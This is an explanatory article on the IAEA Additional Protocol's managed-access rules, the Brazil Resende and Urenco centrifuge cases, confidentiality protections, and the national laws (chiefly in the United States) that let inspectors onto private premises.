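The Board does not appear to have approved any additional technique for complementary access under this clause. The Agency has had little need to ask, because the listed categories are broad. A better gamma-ray detector is still a radiation detection device, and a more sensitive mass spectrometer needs no approval because it stays in the laboratory. With better laboratory analysis, the Agency can learn far more from a swipe sample than it could in 1997, although what inspectors do on site has not changed.

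## Managed access and the protection of sensitive information

Inspectors who look around a factory and wipe its machines may learn things that have no bearing on safeguards, such as how a company makes its products. They may also learn things that would help another country build a bomb. Article 7 of the Protocol therefore lets a state request managed access, under which inspectors still enter but the state keeps certain information from them. A state may ask for this at any place the Agency visits, on three grounds:

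- to prevent the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, such as the design of a gas centrifuge
- to meet requirements for safety or for physical protection (the guards, fences and alarms that prevent theft and sabotage)
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information

If a state requests managed access, the Agency must arrange it with that state. The arrangements may not prevent the Agency from doing what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or from resolving a question or inconsistency.

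### How the committee chose the grounds

INFCIRC/153 already contained a provision similar to managed access. At a state's request, the Agency can draw a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step in a process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without following the material through it. The Secretariat thought the older rules were enough and left managed access out of its first draft of the Protocol. Because the Agency would now be seeking much more information, the second draft added an article allowing managed access for safety and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

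In July 1996 several governments in Committee 24 asked for more grounds for managed access, and Belgium proposed physical protection. Germany later gave the example of site maps that nobody may take off the premises, and Australia noted that states in tense regions may need unusually strict security. Physical protection caused little trouble as a ground because inspectors rarely need to know details such as where the alarms are.

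Germany's main concern was centrifuge technology. It told the committee that one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever taken was an agreement among the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany, which it dated to the late 1950s, to keep this technology secret. In the 1970s, however, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan was an employee, not an inspector, but the Agency recruits inspectors from many countries, and one with the right training could also learn a lot from an open centrifuge.

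Germany wanted managed access to be compulsory. The Secretariat replied that it would be inappropriate to force it on states, and the final text allows a state to request managed access but does not require it to. The Protocol therefore protects centrifuge secrets only if the government concerned makes that request.

The committee considered two broader grounds for managed access but adopted neither. Germany proposed "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it liked, and the chairman noted a general feeling against the phrase. Australia had proposed "national security", which stayed in the chairman's October draft in square brackets. In January 1997 Australia turned against its own wording because governments could interpret it in different ways. It proposed the three grounds that the committee adopted, and Germany accepted the references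 to proliferation and physical protection in place of national security.

The grounds for managed access in Article 7 describe kinds of harm, so the Agency can at least ask what the harm would be. It has no means of questioning a government's decision to classify information. A state that wants to hide the range of a new radar has no obvious ground under Article 7 unless the manufacturer's trade secrets are also at stake. The United States avoided this limit by including a national security exclusion in its own Protocol.

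### Who decides what inspectors need to see

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the state alone decides which information is, for example, commercially sensitive, while the Agency decides which activities are necessary. The text does not explicitly give the Agency that decision. The United States and Greece wanted the article to refer to activities that the Agency "deems necessary". The chairman thought the addition superfluous, since there was a general understanding that the Agency would judge. A state could cite the missing words to dispute this, but it would have to explain why the record shows nobody contradicting the chairman.

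Brazil also tried to weaken the limit. Its proposal would still have barred states from using managed access to stop the Agency from resolving an inconsistency, but would have let them use it to block more general checks for undeclared work. A state could then have covered everything in a building on a nuclear site if the Agency had not yet found an inconsistency about that building. The committee kept the limit for both purposes.

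Germany objected to the Secretariat's phrase "determine the absence" of undeclared activities, arguing that nobody can prove absence. The Secretariat answered that it could do so at a particular location but not across a whole state. The committee settled on providing "assurance", and the United States added the word "credible".

In most visits the two judgements do not conflict. At the workshop with 2,500 unexplained rotor tubes a year, for example, the state may regard the machine settings as secret, but inspectors do not need them to find out where the tubes went. They do need the quantities and customers' names in the shipping records, even though the owner may well regard the names as commercially sensitive. The state could black out the prices but would have to show the rest or account for the tubes in another way.

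Managed access also does not reduce what the state must declare. The state must still report the scale of the workshop's production under Article 2, even if the workshop's methods are secret.

The US rule for commercial premises is slightly less strict than Article 7. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if managed access prevents inspectors from fully achieving their aims, American officials must make "every reasonable effort" to provide alternative means. Article 7 forbids arrangements that prevent the Agency from doing what is necessary, even if the state has tried hard to find a substitute.

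### How a state hides information without hiding the building

Article 7 lists no managed-access techniques. The best-known list is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections, and the US rule repeats parts of it, including removing sensitive papers from offices and "shrouding" displays, stores and equipment.

| Technique | What stays hidden | What inspectors can still do |
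|---|---|---|
| Removing papers, switching off screens | Data, drawings, customers | Examine the room and its equipment |
| Covering equipment | Shape, maker, settings | See its size and connections, use detectors through the cover, take swipes around it |
| Agreed route through a building | Rooms and objects away from the route | Work out what the building is for |
| Random choice of rooms | The rooms not chosen | Examine the chosen rooms fully |
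| Entry by a single inspector | Nothing from that inspector | Rely on a colleague's account |
| Photographs that the state takes or checks | Sensitive objects in the background | Keep a record for comparison at the next visit |
| Instruments that give only a yes or no | The full measurement | Learn whether a limit has been exceeded |

In its 2016 guidance, the IAEA gives agreed routes as its example of managed access. A route may avoid areas that would be dangerous for inspectors, but it must let them thoroughly understand the building's function.

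Random selection works only if inspectors choose the rooms after they arrive. Suppose a building has 20 similar rooms and the state will open five. If the evidence is in one room, inspectors have a 25% chance of finding it on one visit, and about a 68% chance over four visits if they choose afresh each time and the evidence stays where it is. If the evidence is spread over three rooms, the chance of finding some of it on one visit is about 60%. If the state chooses the rooms, the chance is zero, because it can leave out the ones with evidence. Random selection does not help when the Agency has a question about a particular room, because inspectors then need to see that room.

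Limits on photographs matter less if inspectors can look at the pictures again later. INFCIRC/153 already lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to examine it. A state could treat photographs the same way, keeping them in a cabinet under an Agency seal so that the next team can check whether the room they show has changed.

#### Yes-or-no instruments

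A detailed radiation measurement can reveal the exact composition of nuclear material, which a state may want to keep secret. The usual solution is an "information barrier", a detector and a computer inside a closed case with only a green and a red light on the outside. In the earlier example, a block enriched to 4.5% gave 900 counts a second, and each percentage point added 200. With an instrument set to turn red above 1,000 counts a second, inspectors would learn whether a similar block exceeded 5%, but not whether it was at 3% or 4.8%.

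The state and the Agency both have to trust a device that shows inspectors only a pass-or-fail light instead of the full measurement. A device built by the state might be rigged to always show green, and one built by the Agency might secretly store the full measurement. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take apart.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 11 September 2012* (2012) contains a summary of an expert meeting that the Netherlands and Germany held on verifying a future ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. One speaker, the Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser, expected former weapons plants to need information barriers because their owners would not want to reveal the isotopic composition of what they once made. The need is weaker in states without nuclear weapons, which should have no weapons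 production to conceal.

### A centrifuge plant with its centrifuges hidden

Managed access has been used longest at centrifuge enrichment plants, where it began before the Protocol existed. Urenco, a company that Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom set up under a 1970 treaty, treats its centrifuges as a "black box" that only the supplier's specialists may open. According to the Conference on Disarmament summary, even the United States and France, which have plants with these machines, do not know what is inside them.

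Between 1980 and 1983, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, six countries with the technology worked out an inspection method with the Agency and Euratom, the European safeguards authority. The method lets inspectors into the cascade halls a limited number of times each year, typically unannounced. The operator may delay them by up to two hours, and they must follow routes agreed in advance. Ben Dekker, a Dutch safeguards adviser, described this to the 2012 meeting as the first experience of managed access, although these visits are inspections under the older agreement. His colleague Bart Dal listed ten such visits in a year, along with eleven interim inspections, one annual stocktaking, and complementary access with managed access.

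At the same meeting, Therese Renis of the IAEA named three ways an operator could cheat at a centrifuge enrichment plant: diverting declared uranium, enriching undeclared uranium, or enriching uranium further than declared. Inspectors can look for each without seeing inside a centrifuge.

Suppose a plant receives 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) and turns it into a product at 4.5% and leftover "tails" at 0.25%. All the uranium and all the uranium-235 that enter must also leave, so the amount of product is:

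100 × (0.711 − 0.25) ÷ (4.5 − 0.25) ≈ 10.8 tonnes

The remaining 89.2 tonnes are tails. If the operator stole 1.7 tonnes of the product, containing about 75 kilograms of uranium-235 (the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium), the cylinders leaving the plant would be 1.7 tonnes short. Inspectors can detect the shortfall with scales and detectors outside the cascade hall.

An operator could secretly bring in 5 extra tonnes of natural uranium and remove the 540 kilograms of extra product and the matching tails, and the declared 100 tonnes would still balance. To detect this, inspectors look for undeclared cylinders and for places where someone could connect one, which means examining the pipes and valves in the hall.

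To enrich beyond the declared level, the operator would have to pass product through the cascades again or connect them differently. Inspectors could see changes to the pipework from outside the machines, and swipe samples may also pick up highly enriched particles. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* lists short-notice inspections, visits to the cascade halls and swipe samples as the ways to verify that there is no undeclared production.

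| Possible violation | Where the evidence is | Do inspectors need to see inside the centrifuge? |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting declared uranium | Weights and enrichment of cylinders | No |
| Enriching undeclared uranium | Extra cylinders, extra connections | No |
| Enriching beyond the declared level | Pipework, swipes, measurements on pipes | No |
| Understating the plant's capacity | Number, size and performance of the machines | It would help |

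The last row shows the main drawback of the black box. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, and about 5,400 of them are enough to turn natural uranium into 90% enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant with a declared capacity of 100,000 units a year could deliver 130,000, the hidden surplus would be enough for more than five such quantities a year. But the operator would still need undeclared uranium and somewhere to connect it, so the inspectors' check on the pipes matters more than an exact figure for capacity.

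The Netherlands and Germany apply the Protocol, and the Agency draws the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in both countries remains in peaceful use. It has reached this conclusion without learning how the centrifuges there work.

### Brazil's panels at Resende

The same method caused a public dispute when Brazil used it without first agreeing on the details. Early in 2004, Agency inspectors visited the unfinished enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and found equipment behind walls and coverings. Brazil had no Additional Protocol, although its ambassador to the United States said the government was carefully considering one, according to *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections* in Arms Control Today. The dispute therefore arose under Brazil's safeguards agreement, not Article 7, but it involved the same conflict between secrecy and verification.

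Brazil argued that its centrifuges were novel and commercially sensitive, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). It claimed they were up to 30% more efficient than earlier designs and that competitors could copy them if anyone saw them. It offered to let inspectors test the surrounding area and the uranium entering and leaving the plant, but the Agency wanted to see more of the equipment to make sure that nobody was diverting uranium to weapons.

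The offer would have let the Agency check the declared balance. But it would have been weak at detecting undeclared uranium fed in behind the panels, because inspectors could not have seen any extra connections.

In October 2004 Brazil announced that inspectors could see the pipes and valves, while other components would stay behind panels. Inspectors visited the next day. Arms Control Today reported the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission as saying that the Agency was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access". A team returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the plant's design. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* quoted an IAEA spokeswoman as saying that the Agency was still assessing how to inspect the plant, but the two sides reached agreement soon afterwards. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006.

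Each side gave up something it could do without. Inspectors could follow the pipes and so look for all three kinds of cheating, while Brazil kept its machines hidden. The Agency lost the chance to judge the plant's capacity by eye and could not rule out rumours that Brazil was hiding the origin of its technology. Arms Control Today's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions suspicions that the design came from Urenco or Pakistan. A stolen design would have embarrassed Brazil, but having one would not in itself have meant that Brazil was diverting nuclear material.

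Critics feared a precedent, and *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (*Science*, 2004) warned that the outcome would guide Iran and any other NPT member that built an enrichment plant. Iran did not take up this option. Inspectors later reported the numbers and types of centrifuges at its Natanz plant, and the worst disputes with Iran concerned places and activities it had not declared.

### Flagging sensitive places in advance

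The Resende dispute lasted for months, but during complementary access the Agency and the state may have two hours to agree on what to cover from view. To save time, Article 7.b lets a state submitting its Article 2 declaration identify the places where it may want managed access.

The Secretariat had wanted states to indicate in their declarations where managed access might be needed. South Africa said twice that it was impractical to give up-to-date information for every building the Agency might visit. In January 1997 Belgium, Germany and South Korea proposed deleting the provision. The United States and seven other countries defended it, noting that the draft required advance notice only "to the extent possible", so a state could still ask for managed access later. The Secretariat reported that states had used the procedure fully and easily in the field trials, and that it had helped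 to avoid surprises. A state had to indicate only the places, not the form managed access would take. The committee kept the provision but changed "shall" to "may", so a state that gives no advance notice loses no rights.

Flagging a building draws the Agency's attention to it. An honest government may accept this drawback because it gains time to prepare covers and routes. A government with something to hide has little reason to flag the building, and may prefer to raise its concerns when inspectors arrive.

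Neither the Protocol nor the negotiating record specifies how long before a visit a state must ask for managed access, or what happens if the state and the Agency have not agreed when the notice period ends. The state can argue that Article 7 obliges the Agency to make arrangements, and that this takes time. The Agency can reply that no provision extends the notice period for this purpose. In the earlier example of the research centre, the national authority and the inspectors needed 45 minutes to agree on covering the prototypes. If they had still been arguing when the notice period ended, the sensible course would have been to let the inspectors into the rest of the store while one of them watched the closed room.

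Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that states and the Agency could settle such matters in the Subsidiary Arrangements. The Hexapartite rules show that this can work, because they fix the maximum delay and the routes before inspectors set out. Under Article 7.c, a state may use managed access even while any necessary Subsidiary Arrangements are pending, so it can protect sensitive information in the meantime.

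### Protecting information after the visit

Inspectors will always learn some confidential information, because a state may not use managed access to withhold what the Agency needs. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the Agency to "take every precaution" to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it learns through safeguards. The Agency may give specific information about a state to the Board and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but it may not otherwise publish or share it. Governments wanted stronger guarantees for the Protocol.

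Japan pointed out in July 1996 that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality, while the Secretariat's draft promised only "a stringent regime". Governments suggested several ways of making the promise harder to break:

- Germany wanted each member state to treat a leak by Agency staff as a breach of its own secrecy laws.
- Spain wanted the Protocol to set out the Agency's responsibility if it failed.
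- South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to monitor the system.
- Brazil wanted the Agency and the affected state to use all available means against whoever was responsible.

The Protocol included none of these proposals in that form. The Secretariat argued that practical measures needed constant updating and that a treaty would freeze them. Article 15 therefore requires a stringent regime with principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. The regime covers information from both ordinary inspections and complementary access, because Germany, Iran, the United States and others insisted on wording that included both.

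The Agency restricts sensitive files to staff who need them, and staff must keep secrets after they leave, but these rules are hard to enforce. Brazil observed in October 1996 that it would be difficult to prosecute a former inspector, who might be living in a country where the leak is not a crime. A company whose design leaked could not easily sue the Agency either, because paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153 leaves the state and the Agency to settle claims for damage under international law. The company would have to persuade its government to act.

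Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in January 2010 that they knew of no case in which the Agency had breached its duty under paragraph 5. There is still no publicly known case of an inspector passing on a company's trade secrets. The lack of known cases is reassuring but weak evidence, because a company that discovered a leak would have good reason to keep quiet, and stolen know-how is hard to trace to one visitor.

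Other information has leaked. In 2009 the press published passages from an internal Agency assessment of Iran's suspected weapons work. In November 2012 hackers posted the contact details of more than a hundred nuclear experts, which the Agency said came from an old server. In February 2023 journalists reported the discovery of highly enriched uranium particles at Iran's Fordow plant before the Director General had reported it to the Board. The Director General's confidential reports on Iran also routinely appear in the press within hours of reaching member states, and any of those states could be the source.

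These cases concern politics more than industry, but they matter to governments deciding how much to show. A state under suspicion has to expect that an awkward finding will become public before it can explain it. A centrifuge company has less to fear from publicity, because newspapers are not interested in technical details such as its bearings.

### Whether managed access can hide a violation

A small object can stay hidden under a cover. A significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, would fit in a metal cube about 11 centimetres on a side. With five millimetres of lead around it to suppress its main gamma-ray signal, the package would weigh some 33 kilograms and could fit inside many shrouded machines. Design work is even easier to conceal, since inspectors cannot tell from a blank screen what was on it a minute earlier. The state also decides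 what counts as sensitive, so it can claim a trade secret in bad faith, and nobody outside the company will be able to disprove the claim quickly.

However, most of these items were easy to hide anyway. A government with two hours' notice can drive a 33-kilogram package away. Covering it in the room is a worse way to hide it, because inspectors know exactly what they have not seen. They can ask staff to lift the cover in stages or let one inspector look underneath, or they can take swipes from the object while the company's engineers watch. Plutonium is harder to conceal under a cover because its neutrons pass through cloth or a thin panel. Production is harder still to conceal, because it needs pipes, tanks, power and ventilation that extend beyond whatever the state has covered.

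The United States told the committee that managed access had worked in its arms control agreements and bilateral inspections with the former Soviet Union, giving assurance of compliance while protecting secrets. Governments sought this protection as a condition of opening so many places to the Agency, and several already doubted whether they could open private factories at all. Without managed access, they would probably have opened fewer places, and inspectors would have seen nothing in the rest.

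The risk depends mostly on how firmly the Agency uses its right to judge what is necessary. An inspector facing a covered object and an indignant factory manager may be tempted to accept a vague explanation. If the Agency accepts too little, it can reach a favourable conclusion that the evidence does not support. If it insists and the state refuses, it should record that the question is still open. At Resende the Agency insisted on seeing the pipes but not the centrifuges, which was reasonable because undeclared uranium would have had to enter through the pipes.

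## How national law carries inspectors onto private premises

An Additional Protocol binds the state that concludes it, not the people who own its factories and laboratories. The government therefore needs a domestic law that obliges owners to admit inspectors, or at least gives officials the power to secure access if an owner refuses. Without one, a factory manager could turn inspectors away even though the government had accepted the Protocol in good faith.

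The United States, whose law protects owners strongly, took more than ten years to put such a law and its Protocol into effect. It signed the Protocol in June 1998, and the Senate approved it in March 2004. Hirsch explains that the treaty was not self-executing, so Congress had to legislate before the United States could fulfil it. Congress passed the Act, now chapter 88 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, in December 2006. President George W. Bush divided the work of implementing it among several departments in February 2008, and the Protocol entered into force in January 2009.

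### From the Agency's notice to the owner

The IAEA deals with the US government rather than the company. It sends its notice to the State Department, which passes it to the agency responsible for the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles nuclear plants and other licensed premises. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, handles most other private premises, including uranium mines and factories that make nuclear equipment.

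Inspectors may not enter until the government has given written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge. Under the U.S. Code, this notice must specify:

- the purpose of the visit
- the basis for selecting the place
- the activities that inspectors will carry out
- when the visit should begin and how long it should last
- the inspectors' names and titles

Under Article 4.c of the Protocol, the Agency only has to give the state its reasons and the planned activities, so American officials must get the remaining details before they can write to the owner. If they cannot reach anyone, they may post the notice prominently at the location. Each visit needs a new notice.

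The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Complementary Access*, the regulation for commercial premises, provides for notice by fax, with questions on whether the owner consents and whether the company wants an advance team. This team of officials arrives before the inspectors, at the government's expense, to arrange practical matters and help the company prepare. Its help includes identifying any technology covered by US arms export rules, which inspectors may not see without government authorisation. An advance team may not be available on only 24 hours' notice.

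American officials stay with the inspectors throughout. At commercial premises they form a Host Team, and at licensed plants the NRC sends an employee. The Act requires the government to keep the escort small. At private premises it also bars from the escort staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and of the two agencies that enforce safety rules in workplaces and mines. Congress presumably wanted to reassure owners that officials would not use a nuclear visit to look for unrelated violations.

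The leader of the Host Team decides whether each of the inspectors' requests is consistent with the Protocol. If the leader refuses a request to see a machine, the inspectors cannot overrule the refusal on the spot, but the Agency can take the matter up with the US government.

### When the owner refuses

Under the U.S. Code, an owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". This rule reflects the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a business without consent, but it recognised exceptions for closely regulated industries.

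If the owner of commercial premises does not consent within four hours, the Bureau asks a federal judge for an administrative search warrant. The judge hears only the government's side unless the government requests otherwise, so the owner cannot use a hearing to gain time. Officials must submit an affidavit that the Protocol allows the visit and that inspectors will keep to the activities in Article 6. The affidavit must also list the areas, items and documents to be searched, and state that officials selected the place on one of two grounds:

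- They have probable cause, from specific evidence, to believe that information someone had to report is incorrect or incomplete, and that the place contains evidence of this.
- They followed a "reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria".

The neutral plan suits places that the Agency may visit selectively, such as uranium mines. Random selection would be the easiest plan to defend in court, but the Secretariat chooses places by judgement and keeps its plans internal, so government lawyers may find it hard to show a judge which criteria it applied.

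Warrants are harder to get for factories and laboratories outside a nuclear site. If the workshop with 2,500 unexplained rotor tubes a year were in Ohio, the Agency would need only a question about the declaration to request access, but a judge would want specific evidence that someone had failed to report what the law required. A surplus of that size might be enough, but a vaguer doubt probably would not. The neutral plan would not help either, because the Agency has no right to visit such places on a selective basis.

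The Act allows entry without consent or a warrant only at places on a nuclear site where the Agency has given two hours' notice or less, and only as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. Hirsch thinks a warrant would rarely be necessary in such cases, since the NRC probably licenses the building and can require its licensees to provide access. NRC regulations require licensees to allow any visit the NRC has approved.

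An owner may refuse consent, but anyone who wilfully refuses, delays or disrupts a visit that the Act authorises commits an offence. The natural reading seems to be that the Act authorises a visit only once the owner has consented, a judge has issued a warrant or the two-hour exception applies. On that reading, the provisions are compatible.

The Act allows a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation and counts each day of obstruction as a separate violation. Under the U.S. Code, courts can also imprison offenders for up to five years and order a company to comply. Prison and a court order are probably the stronger threats, because a company with valuable secrets might regard the fine as affordable and can delay paying it by asking for a hearing and then appealing.

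### Britain, Japan and Euratom

Britain relies less on the owner's consent than the United States does. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 gives the Agency's inspectors a right of access in domestic law and makes it an offence to obstruct them. British officials have separate powers to enter premises to look for information that someone should have supplied under the Protocol. An owner who refuses entry therefore risks prosecution immediately, whereas an American owner risks it only after a judge has issued a warrant.

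Japan amended its main nuclear regulation law in 1999, the year its Protocol entered into force. The law lets people designated by the IAEA enter business premises in the presence of Japanese officials, and makes it an offence to refuse them entry. However, Japanese officials generally enforce administrative inspections of this kind through penalties rather than by force, so an owner willing to accept the punishment could keep inspectors out.

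In the EU, if someone opposes an inspection by the European Commission's own nuclear inspectors, the Euratom Treaty has the Commission ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If there is danger in delay, the Commission may issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. These powers are for Euratom's inspections, so member states still need national laws for complementary access to places Euratom does not inspect, such as a factory that has never held nuclear material.

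### Whether a warrant can arrive within 24 hours

The timetable below applies the American rules to the workshop in Ohio. The times are invented, except the 24 hours' notice and the four hours the owner has to reply.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The Agency gives notice of a visit at 09:00 on Tuesday |
| 10:00 | The State Department passes the notice to the Bureau |
| 11:00 | The Bureau faxes the owner and asks for consent |
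| 15:00 | The owner has not agreed, and government lawyers apply for a warrant |
| 19:00 | A judge issues the warrant |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The inspectors and the Host Team enter |

The procedure fits in the time available only if the lawyers have drafted the affidavit before the owner refuses and can find a judge that evening. If they start writing at 15:00, or if the judge asks for more evidence, the inspectors will probably be late. The Act instructs judges to issue warrants "promptly" but sets no deadline. Hirsch, discussing an earlier bill with the same instruction, notes that a judge is not obliged to follow it.

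The government usually has much longer to prepare. When the Agency asks for an explanation before visiting a factory, the Bureau gives the company 15 days to respond, and officials can draft the affidavit in the meantime. If the Agency skips this request, the government may first learn of the problem when the notice arrives. The United States has told the Agency that it foresees no circumstances in which skipping the request would be necessary on its territory.

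Refusals also seem to be rare. According to Hirsch, American companies had received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2004, and only one had refused consent. Companies subject to complementary access have similar reasons to protect their secrets, so the comparison is fair, though a company with something to hide would be more likely to refuse than the average chemical plant.

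If the warrant comes late or not at all, the United States' obligation to the Agency depends on the place. For the workshop, the Protocol requires "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the Agency by other means without delay. Officials might obtain delivery records from the workshop's customers while they continue to seek the warrant. Hirsch argues that a state is "unable" to give access, and so qualifies for this exception, only when access would conflict with a fundamental law. A judge's refusal on Fourth Amendment grounds would meet that standard, but a government lawyer's delay would not.

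The Protocol allows no substitute for access to a uranium mine, so the United States would be in breach if the owner's refusal kept inspectors out when the notice period ended. Because mining is closely regulated, the Constitution might well allow officials to enter a mine without a warrant. The 2003 bill that Hirsch describes would have let them do so whenever the Fourth Amendment permitted. The Act is stricter. It normally requires consent or a warrant when the notice is longer than two hours, which makes it slightly harder for the United States to meet its unconditional duty to provide access.

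The fallback for undeclared places is also limited. The Bureau may ask a neighbour for access to an adjacent location, but the neighbour can refuse without giving a reason too.

### What the United States can withhold

The United States may keep a place out of the system altogether, in which case officials do not have to consider the owner's rights. Article 1.b of its Protocol excludes any case in which the Agency would gain access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places or information associated with them. Under this national security exclusion, officials can leave a place out of the declaration or turn inspectors away. Article 1.c also lets them admit inspectors with restrictions, known as managed access, for the same purpose.

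The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) records testimony by Linton Brooks, the official in charge of the nuclear weapons complex, that the government could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation" and that the Agency could not challenge the decision. He added that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption", but the Agency cannot check whether officials keep to that limit.

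The exclusion exists because a nuclear-weapon state may legally possess nuclear material that it has never declared. Finding undeclared plutonium at an American weapons laboratory would not point to a violation, as it would in Germany. The government has therefore told the Agency that it expects visits to help improve the methods inspectors use in states without nuclear weapons instead.

The US Protocol repeats the model text except for the exclusion and its related form of managed access. Domestic law and official statements create further differences in practice.

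| Subject | Model text | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a place on national security grounds | Not allowed | Allowed by the US Protocol |
| Managed access | Three grounds | The same grounds, plus national security |
| Undeclared places | Any location the Agency specifies | Regulations for commercial premises cover places to which the government has agreed |
| Environmental samples | Allowed at every type of place | Barred by statute unless the President approves and reports to Congress |
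| Information that may raise a question | Not restricted | The government expects the Agency to consider only whether the civil declaration is complete, correct and internally consistent |

Before inspectors may take an environmental sample in the United States, the President must determine that the sampling is necessary to improve the Agency's ability to detect secret nuclear work in a state without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance. The United States must also either have had enough opportunity to consult the Agency or have invited the sampling. The government has separately said that it will not allow samples at current or former weapons production sites.

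A President would struggle to complete this procedure within 24 hours. It also blocks most of what inspectors could do at an undeclared place, because they must take samples there first. Unless the President approves the sampling or the government voluntarily allows more access, the Agency in practice cannot enter an undeclared American barn or warehouse.

Congress based this restriction on the national security exclusion, but the restriction is wider. The exclusion covers cases where access would reach sensitive activities, while the statute also bars swipes in an ordinary pump factory if they would not help the Agency detect secret work abroad. A state without nuclear weapons that passed such a law would breach its Protocol. The argument that the United States law is consistent with the US Protocol is weak, since Article 1.b contains no such condition.

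### The complaint of unequal treatment

States without nuclear weapons accept inspections that the United States can decline. Several governments raised a commercial objection during the negotiation. There is also a political objection, that states with nuclear weapons set rules for others that they do not fully accept themselves.

The United States first answered the commercial objection in 1967, when President Johnson promised to open US civil nuclear plants to safeguards. President Bush made the same argument for the Protocol in the White House's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2002), writing that the United States intended to show that other countries would suffer no commercial disadvantage by accepting the same safeguards on its own civil nuclear activities. According to the Senate committee, the American signature also helped persuade many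 states to sign early. By March 2004, 81 states had signed, nearly five years before the US Protocol entered into force.

On paper, this reply answers most of the commercial objection, because American factories must report the same activities and can receive the same kinds of visit. But their burden has been lighter in practice. Hirsch counts only 18 IAEA inspections in the United States between 1980 and 2004, under the older agreement, although the government had made more than 250 facilities eligible. All those since 1993 were at the government's request, to safeguard material it no longer needed for weapons. The Agency has good reason to spend its limited budget elsewhere, since visits cannot show that a state allowed to own nuclear weapons has none, but a German manufacturer is still more likely to receive inspectors than an American one.

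The correct reply to the political objection is that the NPT itself distinguishes between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, and that the United States had no duty to accept an Additional Protocol. No wording in a protocol could remove that distinction. The sampling restriction is harder to defend. The government's main argument for joining was that other states would follow its example, yet the Act provides that "setting a good example of cooperation" cannot make environmental sampling necessary.

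## Reports after a visit and what follows a refusal

After a visit, the Agency owes the state an account of it. Article 10 of the Protocol requires the Agency to tell the state:

- what activities it carried out, within 60 days of carrying them out
- the results of its work on any question or inconsistency it had raised, as soon as possible and within 30 days of establishing them
- the conclusions it has drawn from its work under the Protocol, once a year

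The 30-day period begins when the Agency establishes the results, so it does not limit how long the laboratories take. In the example of the warehouse with the steel cylinders, inspectors took swipes on day 42 and the laboratories reported on day 132. The Agency would have to list its activities by day 102, before anyone knew what was on the swipes. The results would be due by day 162, if the laboratory report counts as establishing them. The list of activities will rarely surprise a state whose officials accompanied the inspectors, but it gives both sides a written record if they later disagree about what happened.

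The 30-day rule applies only to questions and inconsistencies. If inspectors take swipe samples in a store on a nuclear site to check that nothing there is undeclared, and the samples are clean, the Agency does not have to report that result separately. The state can infer it from the annual conclusions.

The Agency sends these statements to the national safeguards authority. In its 2016 guidance, the IAEA explains that it does not report directly to plant operators about inspections and suggests that the authority may wish to pass on the results. The owner of a workshop that inspectors have visited therefore depends on the government to learn whether the Agency has resolved its question.

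### The broader conclusion

Every year the Secretariat combines the results of its visits with the state's accounts and declarations, satellite images and any other relevant information. It looks for signs that the state has diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or carried out undeclared nuclear work anywhere on its territory. If it completes its evaluation and finds none, it concludes that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The Agency calls this the broader conclusion and draws it only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

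Complementary access contributes to this conclusion because the visits produce evidence and because the Secretariat considers whether the state allowed them. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the evaluation covers whether the state gave access to sites and other locations as its agreements require. The Agency must also have dealt appropriately with every anomaly and inconsistency it found. A single unresolved refusal can therefore delay the conclusion for the whole country.

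States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion, because once the Agency has drawn it and made the necessary arrangements, the Agency can reduce its routine work at declared plants.

For 2024, the IAEA reported these results for the 190 states where it applied safeguards:

| States | Number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreements in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
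| Both agreements in force, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| States with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| Nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
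| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |

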